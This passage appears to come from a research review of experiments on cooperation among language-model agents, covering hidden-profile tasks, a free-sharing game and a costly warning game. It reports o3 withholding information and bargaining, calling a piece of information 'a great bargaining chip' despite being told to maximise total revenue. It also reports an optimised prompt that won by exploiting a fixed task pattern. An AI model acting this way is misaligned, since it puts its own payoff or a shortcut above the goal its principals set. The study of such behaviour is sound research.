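Unlike members of a team in Marschak's sense, the agents also did not know the information structure, because nobody had told them that their facts differed. On three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents this raised their accuracy from roughly 20 per cent to 37 per cent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 47 per cent. Telling them to be very cooperative raised it only to 24 per cent. A single agent with all the facts reached 73 per cent. People had similar trouble with the same tasks, reaching 38.5 per cent after discussion and 60.4 per cent when they started with all the facts.

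Discussion among agents improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although the larger groups had different tasks. Telling one agent in four to argue against the others raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 23 to 49 per cent but cut that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 89 to 31 per cent.

### When helping costs nothing

In a hidden profile, agents have to work out what is worth saying. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes this difficulty. Ten agents, all copies of one model, play for 20 rounds with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, each of which needs four pieces and earns $10,000. A public directory shows who holds which piece. Sending a piece costs nothing, and the sender keeps a copy. The instructions tell every agent to maximize the system's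 total revenue and to cooperate.

A simple program finishes 204 tasks by requesting what it needs, sending what others request and submitting each task as soon as it can. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of that number. To distinguish withholding information from inability, the researchers also ran one version in which the computer made all the requests and another in which it answered them all truthfully.

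| Model | Normal play | Computer makes requests | Computer answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at requesting and submitting, which is a failure of competence. o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did very well once the computer shared information for them, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three were withholding it. The evidence is strongest for o3, which mentioned withholding, bargaining or putting its own tasks first in about 39 per cent of its private notes, and in one called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude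 Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

The evidence against o3-mini is much weaker. Its output fell from 50 to 17 per cent when the computer made the requests, which a habit of withholding wouldn't explain. In normal play it answered 95 per cent of requests, and almost none of its notes mentioned withholding. With automatic requests, it submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks it was able to finish, down from 95 per cent. Perhaps it couldn't cope with so many messages.

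The researchers tried three remedies:

- They spelled out the best policy, which is to request what you need, send what others request, and submit at once. Output rose by 99 per cent for GPT-5-mini, 83 per cent for o3 and 78 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.
- They paid the sender a bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared. This nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, and raised GPT-5-mini's by 75 per cent.
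- They hid the other agents' revenues, the public notices and each agent's own earlier notes. GPT-4.1-mini's output more than doubled, but only from 12 tasks to 25. Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15 per cent, though the margins of error overlap.

Spelling out the policy changes nobody's payoff, so its success suggests that some agents had chosen a poor plan. GPT-5-mini gained more from the spelled-out policy than from the bonus, although the earlier test had suggested that it was withholding information.

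It is harder to tell which payoff o3 was acting on. An agent that cared only about its own revenue would lose nothing by sending information, but over 20 rounds it might hope to get more by trading it. o3's bargaining fits that aim, but it also fits an agent that wants the highest total revenue and wrongly thinks bargaining will produce it. The bonus doesn't show which explanation is right, because it raises total revenue as well as the sender's own, and it is also a hint that sending is a good idea.

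### When helping has a price

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studies a game in which an agent must give up some reward to help the other. Each of the two agents chooses from a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. In the main version, the unsafe option is always the one that looks best. Before choosing, an agent can either earn 0.35 by answering a question of its own, or give up 0.10 to find out which of the other agent's options is unsafe and then post a warning. An agent earns 0.15 for a correct final choice, and each earns another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

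The table gives the first agent's payoff and then the second's. These payoffs hold if agents answer their own questions correctly, follow warnings, and pick the unsafe option when they get no warning.

| | Second agent queries | Second agent does its own work |
|---|---|---|
| First agent queries | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| First agent does its own work | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

The game is not quite a common-payoff game, because an agent that queries bears the whole cost and gives up its own reward. With these payoffs it is a stag hunt, and an agent should query only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that the other will. If the agents split their total payoff equally, 30 per cent would be enough. When a query costs more than 0.15, each agent does better by not querying even if the other queries, although both are better off if both query than if neither does until the cost reaches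 0.30.

Malenfant tested five large models at query costs from 0 to 0.40. GPT-5.6 Sol queried 99 per cent of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70 per cent at 0.30 and 4 per cent at 0.40. Claude Opus 4.8 always queried at a cost of 0, but did so 46 per cent of the time at 0.30 and 13 per cent at 0.40. An agent concerned only with its own payoff would have stopped at 0.15. Both models kept querying well beyond that and cut back near the cost at which querying stops benefiting the pair.

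The other three had different problems. Muse Spark 1.1 queried 77 per cent of the time when querying was free, but more than a quarter of its replies broke the required format, which is a failure of competence. Nemotron-3 Ultra made similar errors and queried only 49 per cent of the time when querying was free. Claude Fable 5 queried 56 per cent of the time at no cost and 6 per cent at a cost of 0.15, and mostly did its own work instead. Its teams never succeeded, whatever the cost of a query. Fable 5 may have been choosing the safer plan, like a hunter who goes after rabbits, but that would not explain why its teams always failed when querying was free.

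In a second test, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script, so that a query always earned the team bonus, and varied the agent's share of it. When a query costs 0.10, the agent gains by querying only if it gets more than 45 per cent of the bonus. GPT-5.6 Sol never queried when its share was just below this cut-off and always queried when its share was just above it. Nemotron-3 Ultra switched almost as sharply at the cut-off. But across all decisions where querying lowered the agent's own payoff, Claude Opus 4.8 queried 46 per cent of the time and Fable 5 queried 98 per cent. Both models correctly identified which choice gave them the higher payoff, and their explanations sometimes mentioned protecting the other agent from an unsafe choice.

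A team can also succeed without sharing anything. Malenfant used an automatic method to improve Muse Spark's instructions, which raised its team success from 22 to 100 per cent while its querying rate fell from 51 to 0.3 per cent. The new instructions relied on the best-looking option always being unsafe. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed that pattern, and to zero when he made the worst-looking option the unsafe one.

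### What a shared instruction establishes

An instruction to maximize total revenue shows only what the experimenters asked the agent to do. The agent may misunderstand the instruction, pursue other aims as well, or plan badly. o3 bargained even though it had been given a shared goal. Fable 5 identified which choice would give it a higher payoff, but usually helped its scripted partner instead.

Good results don't show that agents share an objective either. An agent that cares only about its own revenue might still answer every request out of habit when it loses nothing by sending information. A more informative experiment would pay the sender a bonus and take the same amount from the other agents, leaving total revenue unchanged. If agents then shared more, they would probably care about their own revenue, though they might instead be treating the bonus as a hint that they should share.

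Malenfant's second test comes close to this, because changing an agent's share of the bonus leaves the team's total payoff the same. GPT-5.6 Sol followed its own payoff almost exactly in that test, but in the full game it had kept querying at costs where a self-interested agent would have stopped. A model's goal may therefore depend on how the task presents the payoffs, so a result from one game may not hold in another. It may not hold for newer models either, since the models named here from the hidden-profile and free-sharing experiments all date from 2025.
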